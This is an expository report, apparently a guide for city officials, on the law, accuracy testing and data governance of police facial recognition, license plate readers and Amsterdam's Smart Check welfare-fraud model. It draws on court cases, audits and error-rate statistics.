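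These rules also apply to experiments. Trento, in northern Italy, tested AI analysis of recordings from street cameras and microphones in EU-funded research projects. In January 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined the city €50,000 and ordered it to delete the data, because the city lacked a proper legal basis and had not made the recordings truly anonymous.

Any resident can complain to such an authority without hiring a lawyer. Courts can go further and strike down the law behind a system. In 2020 Dutch campaign groups and a trade union persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the government had disclosed too little about how it worked for anyone to check it.

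### London: a lawful policy and an unfinished law

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Police there rely on their general common-law powers and on what the Home Office's *Options assessment* describes as a patchwork of legislation and codes. The main limit has come from human rights law, which requires any interference with private life to follow rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In the Bridges case in 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had failed this test because its policy gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.

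In April 2026 London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) won the second big case. Officers had stopped one claimant, Shaun Thompson, near London Bridge after live facial recognition software matched him with a picture of his brother. The other claimant was Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Met's policy of September 2024 still left too much discretion. The judges disagreed, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), because the policy allows the technology in only three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets criteria for the watchlist, requires senior authorisation, and makes officers assess proportionality each time, including the risk of deterring protest. The system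 immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match.

The ruling is narrow. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duties, so the court decided neither point. It also refused to admit expert reports on how effective the technology was and how much of London it could cover. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. A police force elsewhere can safely copy the structure of the Met's policy, but it cannot cite the case as proof that its own cameras are worth the intrusion. In *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, Big Brother Watch announced plans for an appeal.

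The government accepts that the present law is unsatisfactory. On 4 November 2026 it promised a specific statute on facial recognition, independent testing for bias, codes of practice for police and businesses, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a police force from using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The framework would also cover other public bodies. Police could use facial recognition only if they believed that wanted people "could be present" in an area. If Parliament adopts that wording, the condition will be weak, because a wanted person could be present at any large railway station.

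Two weeks later the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. His statement, *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), shows that the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the rules, had not reached Parliament.

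Meanwhile, police use of live facial recognition is growing. In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras on street furniture and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met planned similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Any city that follows London's example now may have to change its procedures when the statute arrives.

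### Norfolk, and when plate readers become a search

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Courts traditionally held that drivers on public roads have no right to privacy in their car's location, because anyone can see it. The Supreme Court qualified this rule in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone locations, about 101 points a day, without a warrant. By five votes to four, the court held that obtaining a week or more of such records is a search and generally requires a warrant, because the records reveal so much about a person's life. But it called its decision narrow and said it did not question the use of ordinary security cameras.

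Legally, license plate readers fall between security cameras and phone records. Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's network of Flock Safety plate readers, whose data police could search without a warrant. Their lawyers said the cameras had logged one resident 526 times in a little over four months, about four times a day.

On 27 January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city of Norfolk. The court found that its Flock cameras do not capture the whole of a person's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. The judge warned that this could change, according to WHRO's *A federal judge ruled Norfolk's Flock surveillance cameras don't invade people's privacy* (2026). Norfolk had 176 cameras at the time.

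In GlobeNewswire's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026), Flock answered the comparison with phone tracking by saying that a fixed reader records a car at a single moment. The company's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said that more than 30 courts had reached the same conclusion as the Norfolk judge. Critics reply that police search records collected over time. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argued on appeal that officers can combine readings with other data to infer who drivers are and whom they know, and ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* stresses that databases from different places are connected.

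The residents have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where their chances are better than the count of 30 courts suggests. In 2021 that court ruled against Baltimore, whose police had hired planes to photograph most of the city in daylight. The pictures showed people only as dots and the tracks broke off every night, but the court held that the police could still reconstruct enough of people's movements to need a warrant. Norfolk's readers leave much larger gaps between sightings, so the city may well win again. But a city that relies on the January ruling should reconsider its position whenever it adds cameras or connects to a neighbour's network, because each addition weakens the argument that won the case.

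California has regulated plate readers by statute, rather than through constitutional law alone, since SB 34 took effect in 2016. A public agency must allow public comment at a public meeting before it starts a plate reader programme. It must also publish a policy that names the purposes, the job titles with access and the retention period, and keep a log of who searched for what and why. It may share readings only with other public agencies, which the state's attorney general interprets as excluding federal and out-of-state agencies. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $2,500.

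SB 34 sets no maximum retention period, though, and police have not always complied with the law. In 2020 the state auditor found that the Los Angeles police had no plate reader policy, four years after the law required one. Of the 320 million images the department had stored, 99.9 percent showed vehicles that were not on a hot list when the camera recorded them.

### Buenos Aires

A court can suspend a surveillance system when a city ignores the safeguards in its own law, as happened in Buenos Aires. In 2019 the city began comparing faces on its cameras with a national list of some 40,000 fugitives. Its legislature later authorised the system on condition that a special commission oversee it. Civil-society groups sued, and a judge suspended the system in April 2022 after finding signs that the city had requested identity data on millions of people who were not on the list. The city denied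 misusing the data.

That September another judge held that the city had acted unconstitutionally by introducing the system without first setting up the required oversight or assessing the effect on privacy. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023. The courts required the city to put these safeguards in place before it resumed using the system, but they did not reject facial recognition itself.

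### The same camera in Lyon, London and Los Angeles

Suppose police want to mount one live facial recognition camera outside a main railway station. The watchlist would contain 1,000 people wanted for offences from shoplifting to murder, and the camera would run every weekday.

| | Lyon | London | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it prohibited? | Yes. A standing watchlist fits none of the exceptions | No, if the station is a crime hotspot and the names meet the Met's criteria | No general federal ban. A California ban covered only police body cameras and expired in 2023 |
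| Is it high-risk? | Even a permitted use would be, from December 2027 | No such legal category | No federal equivalent |
| What must come first? | A French law allowing an exception, a rights assessment, and permission for each use | Senior authorisation, a proportionality assessment and a data protection assessment | A change to the 2021 police policy, which limits officers to searches of booking photographs |
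| Who can challenge it? | Anyone affected, through the data protection authority or the courts | Anyone affected, through judicial review or the data protection regulator | Mainly someone whom police stop or arrest after a match, under the Fourth Amendment |

Lyon could not make the plan legal by treating it as part of France's trial of algorithmic video surveillance, because the law authorizing that trial excludes facial recognition. In London the plan could go ahead, but the police would have to justify including shoplifters on the list as well as murderers. Los Angeles has the fewest written legal restrictions, and a single camera is unlikely to amount to the long-term tracking in Carpenter. If the camera also read number plates, SB 34 would apply to the plates but not to the faces, even though faces are more sensitive and people cannot leave them at home the way they can leave a car.

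### Where critics find gaps

Lyon's police might record the video and search it that evening. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28* reports that European Commission guidelines generally treat a delay as significant, and the search as outside the ban, once the person filmed has probably left the place. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) questions in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing".

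Searching recorded footage for one murderer's face is less intrusive than a live scan, but comparing a whole day's recording with a watchlist is just as intrusive. The Act classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk and will prohibit untargeted ones. Police will have to request approval from a judge or an administrative authority beforehand or within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect. These duties start only in December 2027. Until then, people in the footage depend on data protection law and national rules.

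Rights groups also object that governments can choose which exceptions to allow. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office replied, in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, that countries may adopt stricter rules but cannot renegotiate the Act. That would prevent a country from adding a fourth exception, but protection may still differ considerably between neighbouring countries.

The exemption for national security is harder to limit. The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively" for that purpose, whoever runs them. Defenders of the exemption can point out that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and that the Act still covers a camera also used for ordinary policing, because its use is not exclusive. In Britain, Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* criticises a new national security exemption in data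 protection law and weaker duties to log how police use data.

A city has little say over such exemptions. A local policy cannot override a national law such as the French one on intelligence access to plate-reader data. But a city can decide how many readers to install and, within legal limits, how soon to delete the readings, after which nobody can obtain them from the city.

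## Testing accuracy and fairness before people are affected

A lawful system may still be wrong too often to use. It can raise a false alert, flagging someone it should have ignored, or miss a case, such as a stolen car that drives past unnoticed. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. If 10 of 100,000 passers-by are wanted, software that never raised an alert would be 99.99 percent accurate but miss all 10.

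### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything scanned. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, 10 of which belong to wanted people, and the software detects 90 percent of those, or nine people. The number of wrong alerts depends on how often the software wrongly matches one of the other 99,990 faces to someone on the watchlist.

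| False alert rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 faces | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 faces | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 faces | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

Precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f), where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alert rate. If 100 of the 100,000 people were wanted instead of 10, the middle row would have 90 correct alerts and still about 10 false ones, so the same software's precision would rise to 90 percent.

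British police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below one per 1,000 faces in most situations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In the example, about 11 out of 12 alerts would be wrong if a system only just met this standard.

### What London's records show

The Met now does far better than that. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its cameras scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, leading to 962 arrests and 10 false alerts, or about one false alert per 300,000 faces. Its later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, gives 12 false alerts for a similar number of faces.

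Critics have long objected that the police divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which makes almost any system look good. Big Brother Watch cites an independent study of the Met's early trials, in which 14 of the 22 matches that led to a stop were wrong. Only eight of the 42 matches in those trials were correct, according to Police Professional's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The objection was a good one then, but it has less force now because wrong alerts fell from 87.5 percent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, according to the South East Londoner, a local news site.

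However, a system with a low false alert rate can still fail to produce useful alerts. British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The force's false alert rate was about the same as the Met's, but its precision was zero. Either almost nobody on its watchlist came through the stations or the software missed those who did.

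Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved Black people. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports the force's view that the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on the proportion of people scanned who were Black. If a third were, eight or more out of 10 would happen by chance about three times in 1,000. If half were, it would happen about five times in 100. The Met's claim is therefore plausible only if roughly half of the faces belonged to Black people, or if it used a quite different test. The watchlist could also explain the imbalance, since a list with many Black people on it gives a Black passer-by more chances of a false match. The software would then be less at fault, but the effect on the people stopped would be the same.

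### Tests with recruited walkers

To measure how many wanted people a camera misses, testers need to film people whose identities they know, because police records do not show whom it missed. Mansfield (2023) did this in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* for the software that the Met and South Wales Police use. During five real deployments in 2022, some 400 actors, extras and police cadets each walked past the cameras about ten times. Mansfield's team at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, later compared the video to photographs of the walkers mixed with 178,000 custody photographs.

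The software detected the walkers 89 percent of the time. The false alert rate was about one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 people and one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000, because a shorter list has fewer faces that a passer-by could be mistaken for. An earlier version had detected only 72 percent, with one false alert per 1,000 faces.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) reports that detection rates ranged from 91 percent for Asian women to 83 percent for Black women, but Mansfield found that differences by sex and ethnicity were not statistically significant. The rate for people under 20 was 83 percent, significantly lower than for everyone else. This was partly due to the test conditions, because all the under-18s came on the busiest day, when taller people hid them from the camera.

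Mansfield also tested searches with a still photograph, and the software ranked the right person first every time. This result applies only when the person is in the database. These searches have no minimum score, so if the real offender has no record, the software still returns its closest matches, all of them wrong. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after such a search wrongly matched him to someone else of South Asian heritage.

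### Choosing the threshold

The software gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold that the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but causes more false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory showed this when it ran its 2022 video through Corsight Apollo 4, the software that Essex Police use. The figures below come from a run with 180,000 photographs, with the false alert rates divided by ten to match a watchlist of 18,000.

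| Threshold | Walkers detected | False alerts, everyone | False alerts, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 370 |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 63 | 83% | none | none |

At a threshold of 50, the system meets the standard of one false alert in 1,000 overall, but far exceeds that rate for Black women. There were no false alerts for white walkers at that setting. A city that asks only for the average would not see this difference.

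The laboratory judged the software equitable at 55 because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. But only three of the 401 walkers had a false alert at that setting, and the percentages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts. With so few errors, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the groups have equal false-alert rates.

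The same software performed worse in a field test in Essex. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past police vans in Chelmsford, and the cameras detected 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The laboratory's test had compared its walkers with photographs taken the same day, in bright weather, which probably explains part of the gap. A city should plan on the lower figure until its own trial gives a better one.

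Wilding and Booth report that the Cambridge researchers also found the system significantly more likely to detect Black people than others. If two people are wanted for the same offence and the Black one is more likely to be caught, the police are enforcing the law unequally, even though neither has a right to go unnoticed. Four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the actors were, and the researchers thought this was unlikely to be chance alone.

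Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. It later resumed them at a threshold of 55, on the advice of the police's chief scientific adviser. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found that the software disproportionately misidentifies people, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of four out of six. Since April 2026 the force has scanned 353,000 faces without a false alert, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is encouraging about false alerts, but it doesn't show whether the software detects some groups more reliably than others.

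Essex Police's main mistake was not testing its system before using it. Big Brother Watch says the force had scanned 2.5 million people with the untested system. According to Biometric Update, the force had planned to use a threshold of 0.6, which came from the test of the Met's software. Scores from the two suppliers are on different scales, so a threshold that is safe for one cannot be assumed safe for the other.

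### Los Angeles: right plate, wrong list

A plate reader can misread a character or the state that issued the plate. It can also read the plate correctly but match it to an out-of-date hot list. The two errors look the same to the driver, but the city has to fix the first in the reader and the second in the hot list.

The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210.6 million plate readings. Alerts from cameras inside police cars led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles. Another 161 alerts were for vehicles that turned out not to be stolen, which is 32.3 percent of the 498 alerts with either outcome.

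Officers had confirmed all 161 as correct plate matches, so the error probably lay in the hot list. According to the review, a car stays in California's database until the agency that entered it removes it. If that agency is slow, the owner may already be driving the recovered car when a patrol car flags it. Entries from the county sheriff do not expire automatically either, but those that Los Angeles police add by hand lapse after three days. Misreads also occur, and officers can mark an alert as incorrect, but the review does not report how many misreads there were.

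The 32.3 percent is not the error rate of all alerts. Cameras in police cars raised about 50,000 alerts for only 5,911 different plates, since several cars at one scene may all flag the same vehicle. For 4,575 alerts, officers recorded "no action taken" or made no selection, which the software stores the same way. They may have been busy with another call or unable to turn round safely. In another 1,182 cases, officers confirmed the plate but recorded an action that did not match what had happened, often because several crews had made entries for one incident. The categories add up to more than 5,911, so some must overlap. The inspector general warned that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

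The readings come from the whole system, but the recoveries come only from in-car cameras. The department doesn't record outcomes for its roof-mounted cameras in the same application. Dividing the readings by the recoveries gives about 625,000 readings per recovered car, which is therefore too high. The review also doesn't establish how many of the 337 cars police would have found anyway.

Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* wrongly attributed the 32.3 percent to cameras supplied by Flock Safety. The alerts came from another company's cameras in about 1,500 police cars, whereas Flock's cameras stand on poles. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* makes clear that the inspector general's criticism of the department's supplier contracts was a separate finding. A city that responded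 to the 161 alerts by changing its camera supplier would still have the same problem, because it would keep the same hot list.

404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* also goes further than the evidence, because the review does not count how many of the 161 drivers the police stopped. But in 46 of the 68 stops that ended in arrests, officers used high-risk tactics, which usually means calling for backup and drawing their weapons. A driver whose recovered car is still on the list could face the same danger.

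Oakland's cameras raised more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, over 620,000 of them for stolen vehicles or plates, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*, which cites a police report. The total averages about 3,000 alerts a day. Many were probably repeats of the same car, as in Los Angeles. Officers left certain stolen-vehicle alerts switched off, so they did not receive them even when the match was correct. A city should therefore estimate the number of alerts per shift before it buys the cameras, and combine repeated sightings of one car into a single alert.

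### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A system that screens welfare applications is harder to test than a license plate reader because "suspicious" has no clear definition. In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check to choose which applications investigators should examine. An investigation can delay payments that people badly need, and investigators may demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real errors in a higher share of cases.

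The model used 15 data points, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and the city also tried to avoid indirect clues to these traits, such as postal codes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each new application a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each data point affects the score.

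These precautions did not prevent bias. In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The model may have learned prejudice from past investigations, and the remaining data points can still correlate with nationality.

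Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave more weight to past applications that had deserved investigation if the applicant had a Western nationality, and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between a migration background and errors. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, and the model seemed to pick out cases 20 percent more accurately than caseworkers.

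In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding the cases that deserved investigation. Bias also returned, but against different groups. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

There were probably too many flags because the threshold suited the training data but was too low for real applications. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports found no clear reason for the reversed bias. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

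The City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use. But it still includes the claims from before the pilot, including that the model judges applications better than staff do. The entry was last changed in September 2025, nearly two years after the city learned that this claim was wrong.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Whether Smart Check was biased, and against whom, also depends on the measure of bias. Lighthouse Reports used four measures to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model.

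| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

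The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The table implies that caseworkers thought 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, and 60 percent of the non-Dutch. A model with the same error rates for both groups might catch 70 percent of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flag 30 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would make 329 correct flags and 159 wrong ones, so 33 percent of its flags would be wrong. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would make 420 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, so only 22 percent would be wrong. The city would have to give the groups different error rates to make those two percentages equal.

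If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. The base rates are also doubtful, because they come from caseworkers' decisions. If caseworkers checked migrants' applications more closely, they would have found more errors in them.

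Correcting for one group can harm another. After the reweighting, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it. A good score on a fairness measure also does not settle whether a system discriminates unlawfully. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Councillors should choose the measure after hearing from the people the system will score, and record their reasons.

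### What the critics and the city concluded

The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients in Amsterdam, had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. The pilot's results supported this base-rate argument. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the model could not be repaired. Even if it treated migrants fairly overall, it might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes.

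Staff drew different conclusions from the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, told the Pulitzer Center that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but never corrected. Amsterdam has promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

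Groot Wassink was right to stop the project, since the model had failed at both of its purposes. Berkers is right too, and the easiest lesson to apply may be that a city should test its human decisions whether or not it buys software. More consultation might not have won over benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that even a right of appeal only slightly raised their trust in AI decisions.

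### A test plan

A city should first test the system on its own streets or files, with alerts going only to evaluators and nobody acting on them. For plate readers, the evaluators compare each alert with the photograph and then with the current police database to separate misreads from outdated entries. They also drive cars with known plates past the cameras at night and in rain to count the misses. Testing facial recognition requires volunteers, preferably with photographs several years old. For a benefits model, investigators should check a random sample of the applications that the model did not flag, because the cases it missed would otherwise go unnoticed.

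Measuring rare errors requires large samples. If a system produces no false alerts in a given number of passes, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below three divided by that number. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 passes without a false alert, and another 30,000 for each group the city wants to protect. Testers can reduce the number of passes needed by using a much longer watchlist than the real one, as the National Physical Laboratory did, and scaling the error rate down to match the real list's length.

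The acceptable error rate depends on how many readings the system makes. In the example city, the 20 plate readers approved for a one-year trial would together make 100,000 readings a day. Even one false alert per 10,000 readings would mean 10 a day, or 3,650 a year, compared with 70 extra cars recovered. At one per million, there would be about 37 false alerts a year.

The city should write down its stopping rule before it sees any results, because after years of work a project team will nearly always find a reason to continue. The limits below are examples, and each city has to set its own.

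| System | Stop if |
|---|---|
| Plate readers | More than one in ten alerts in any month is wrong after staff have checked it, or recovered cars stay on the hot list for more than a day |
| Facial recognition | Any group has more than one false alert per 1,000 faces, or detection rates differ by more than 10 percentage points between groups |
| Benefits model | It finds no higher share of errors than caseworkers do, or wrongly flags any group over 20 percent more often than another |

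Smart Check's pilot would have failed both conditions in the last row. The same rules should apply after launch, and the system should go back to the silent test whenever its software version or threshold changes.

Many cities rely on staff to catch remaining errors. Under Smart Check's careful process, one employee checked the flag, another investigated and a third decided, after training on the danger of trusting the model too much. In London, by contrast, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest although he showed them several identity documents, according to the South East Londoner. The officers apparently trusted the software's match more than the evidence that it was wrong.

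A human check works only if the person has information that the software lacks, enough time to use it and permission to overrule the software. An officer should check the police database to confirm that a car is still listed as stolen before stopping it, and a caseworker should look at an application before seeing its score. The city can test these checks by planting known false alerts among the real ones during the silent run and counting how many of the false alerts staff reject. If staff accept most of them, the city has to judge the system by its error rate without human checks.

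## Controlling who keeps, searches and shares the data

A plate reader records the movements of people whom nobody is looking for, even if it never raises a false alert. Los Angeles police cameras made about 3.5 million readings a day in August and September 2025. The department keeps readings for five years, so at that rate it would hold about 6.3 billion of them.

A city can limit what happens to these readings by recording less, deleting early, restricting and logging searches, auditing the log and controlling who else has access. It should start by recording less, because it does not have to protect data it never recorded. The supplier's contract must include all of these limits, since the supplier usually runs the software that enforces them.

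### Recording less

San José's police decided to stop recording vehicles at houses of worship and reproductive health clinics, according to Briefly's *San Jose police rein in license-plate reader policies as surveillance-tech debate rages*. A single reading there can reveal something private, and the police miss only the few wanted cars that stop there. Cameras in patrol cars are harder to restrict. In Los Angeles they read plates whenever the car is switched on, and according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General, the department's readers also record plates in open private driveways. The software could discard readings made inside mapped zones.

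A stricter option is to process the plate in the camera. An edge computer holds a copy of the hot list, compares each plate with it, sends on the matches and deletes everything else within seconds. Police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but there is no archive for anyone to search, leak or demand in court. This also means investigators can no longer look up which cars were near a shooting the night before. The city has to keep the hot list current on every device and encrypt it, because a stolen camera could otherwise reveal whom the police are looking for.

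### How long cities keep plate readings

Retention periods for readings that match nothing on a hot list vary from minutes to years.

| Place | Retention period | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in New Hampshire | 3 minutes | State law |
| Norfolk, Virginia | 21 days | State law |
| San José | 30 days, down from one year | Police policy |
| London | One year | Rules for the national police database |
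| Paris | One year | The French law of 2026 |
| New York | Five years | Police policy |
| Los Angeles | Five years, of which officers can search two | Police policy and supplier agreements |

A short retention period limits how much data a thief can steal, how far back a curious officer can look and what another agency can demand. However, the data may already be deleted when an investigation starts late, such as when an owner discovers a burglary after a three-week holiday.

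California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have set a statewide 60-day limit on keeping data, partly because he thought it would make crimes harder to solve. The veto is hard to reconcile with CalMatters' (2025) report that the California Highway Patrol already keeps its data for 60 days and that, a year earlier, the governor's office had called 28 days a balance between safety and privacy.

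Police could replace much of this argument with evidence by recording how old each reading was when it helped a case. After a year, the city could count how many cases it would have lost with a limit of 7, 30 or 60 days. Los Angeles could run a similar check almost immediately. Readings more than two years old are available only through a manager, on special request, so the number of useful requests would show how useful the final three years of storage are. If there are hardly any, the department could delete more than half of its archive with little harm to investigations.

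Police can still keep evidence under a short limit, because an investigator who finds a relevant reading can copy it into the case file, where the ordinary rules for evidence apply. With the 24-hour limit proposed for the example city's 20 plate readers, the police would hold about 100,000 readings at any time, compared with 182.5 million under the Los Angeles rule. The limit has to cover backups and the supplier's copies, and the city should ask partner agencies to delete whatever they have downloaded.

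### Who may search, and for what

In Los Angeles, staff who want to search the archive take a two-hour online course and pass a quiz, which they never have to repeat. Accounts close automatically after 90 days without use, and each weekday an administrator removes users who have left the department. The department adopted this routine after a 2022 audit found inactive accounts still open.

The rules on permitted purposes are much looser than the account rules. They allow searches for criminal, civil, administrative and "non-criminal" investigations and for "situational awareness operations", so an officer could justify almost any work-related search. A city that approved plate readers to recover stolen cars and find missing people should allow searches only for those two purposes.

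It should also treat a search for one plate differently from a request for every car that passed a certain place, because the second exposes many people who have nothing to do with the case. A supervisor could approve the broader searches in advance. Officers would lose some time, but in an emergency they could search first and have the supervisor review the search the next day. Someone also needs to be responsible for each plate added to the hot list. The San Diego Police Department's *Second Modified Surveillance Use Policy* (2026) requires whoever enters a plate by hand to update and delete it.

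Search logs discourage misuse only if someone can make sense of them. Los Angeles records the time, plate, user and stated purpose of each search, and keeps these records for five years. But in Flock's software, officers type the case details and the reason into free-text boxes before picking an offence from a menu. In Motorola's, they type the case details and pick a reason from a list that includes "crime analysis", which could describe nearly any search. The inspector general found the resulting records so inconsistent that spotting misuse takes far more work. Requiring a case or incident number, and having the software check it against police records, would solve most of this and add only a few seconds to each search.

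### What an audit can and cannot find

Los Angeles police policy requires periodic audits of who uses license plate data and how. The department's Audit Division has issued one report, in 2022. The technology bureau reviews search terms every month to check administrative compliance rather than to find misconduct, and it does not formally document these reviews.

In July 2025 the bureau checked the Flock and Motorola systems for searches that used terms including "immigration" and "ICE" (US Immigration and Customs Enforcement), and found none. This is weak evidence that nobody searched on behalf of immigration agents. The inspector general had asked only about ICE, not about other agencies in the same federal department, such as the Border Patrol. The inspection was also a year old when the review appeared. Most importantly, a keyword check would miss an officer who searched for a forbidden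 purpose but typed only "investigation".

Even choosing search terms is tricky. A search for the letters "ice", meant to find Immigration and Customs Enforcement, also finds "police" and "office", while a search for the exact word misses "HSI", the agency's investigative branch.

Pasadena, next to Los Angeles, has also reported that an audit found no misuse. The reliability of such a finding depends on which of the following checks the auditors made.

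| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the log for suspicious words | Users who state a forbidden purpose | Users who state a false or vague one |
| Compare a random sample of searches with case files | Searches with no case behind them | Rare misuse, and searches that borrow a real case number |
| Look for repeated searches of one plate, or of plates linked to staff and their families | Stalking and private curiosity | A single search for a stranger's car |
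| List every agency that has permission to search | Sharing that nobody approved | What those agencies did with the results |
| Inspect the supplier's own access records | Use by the supplier's staff, partners and trial customers | Copies that have already left the system |

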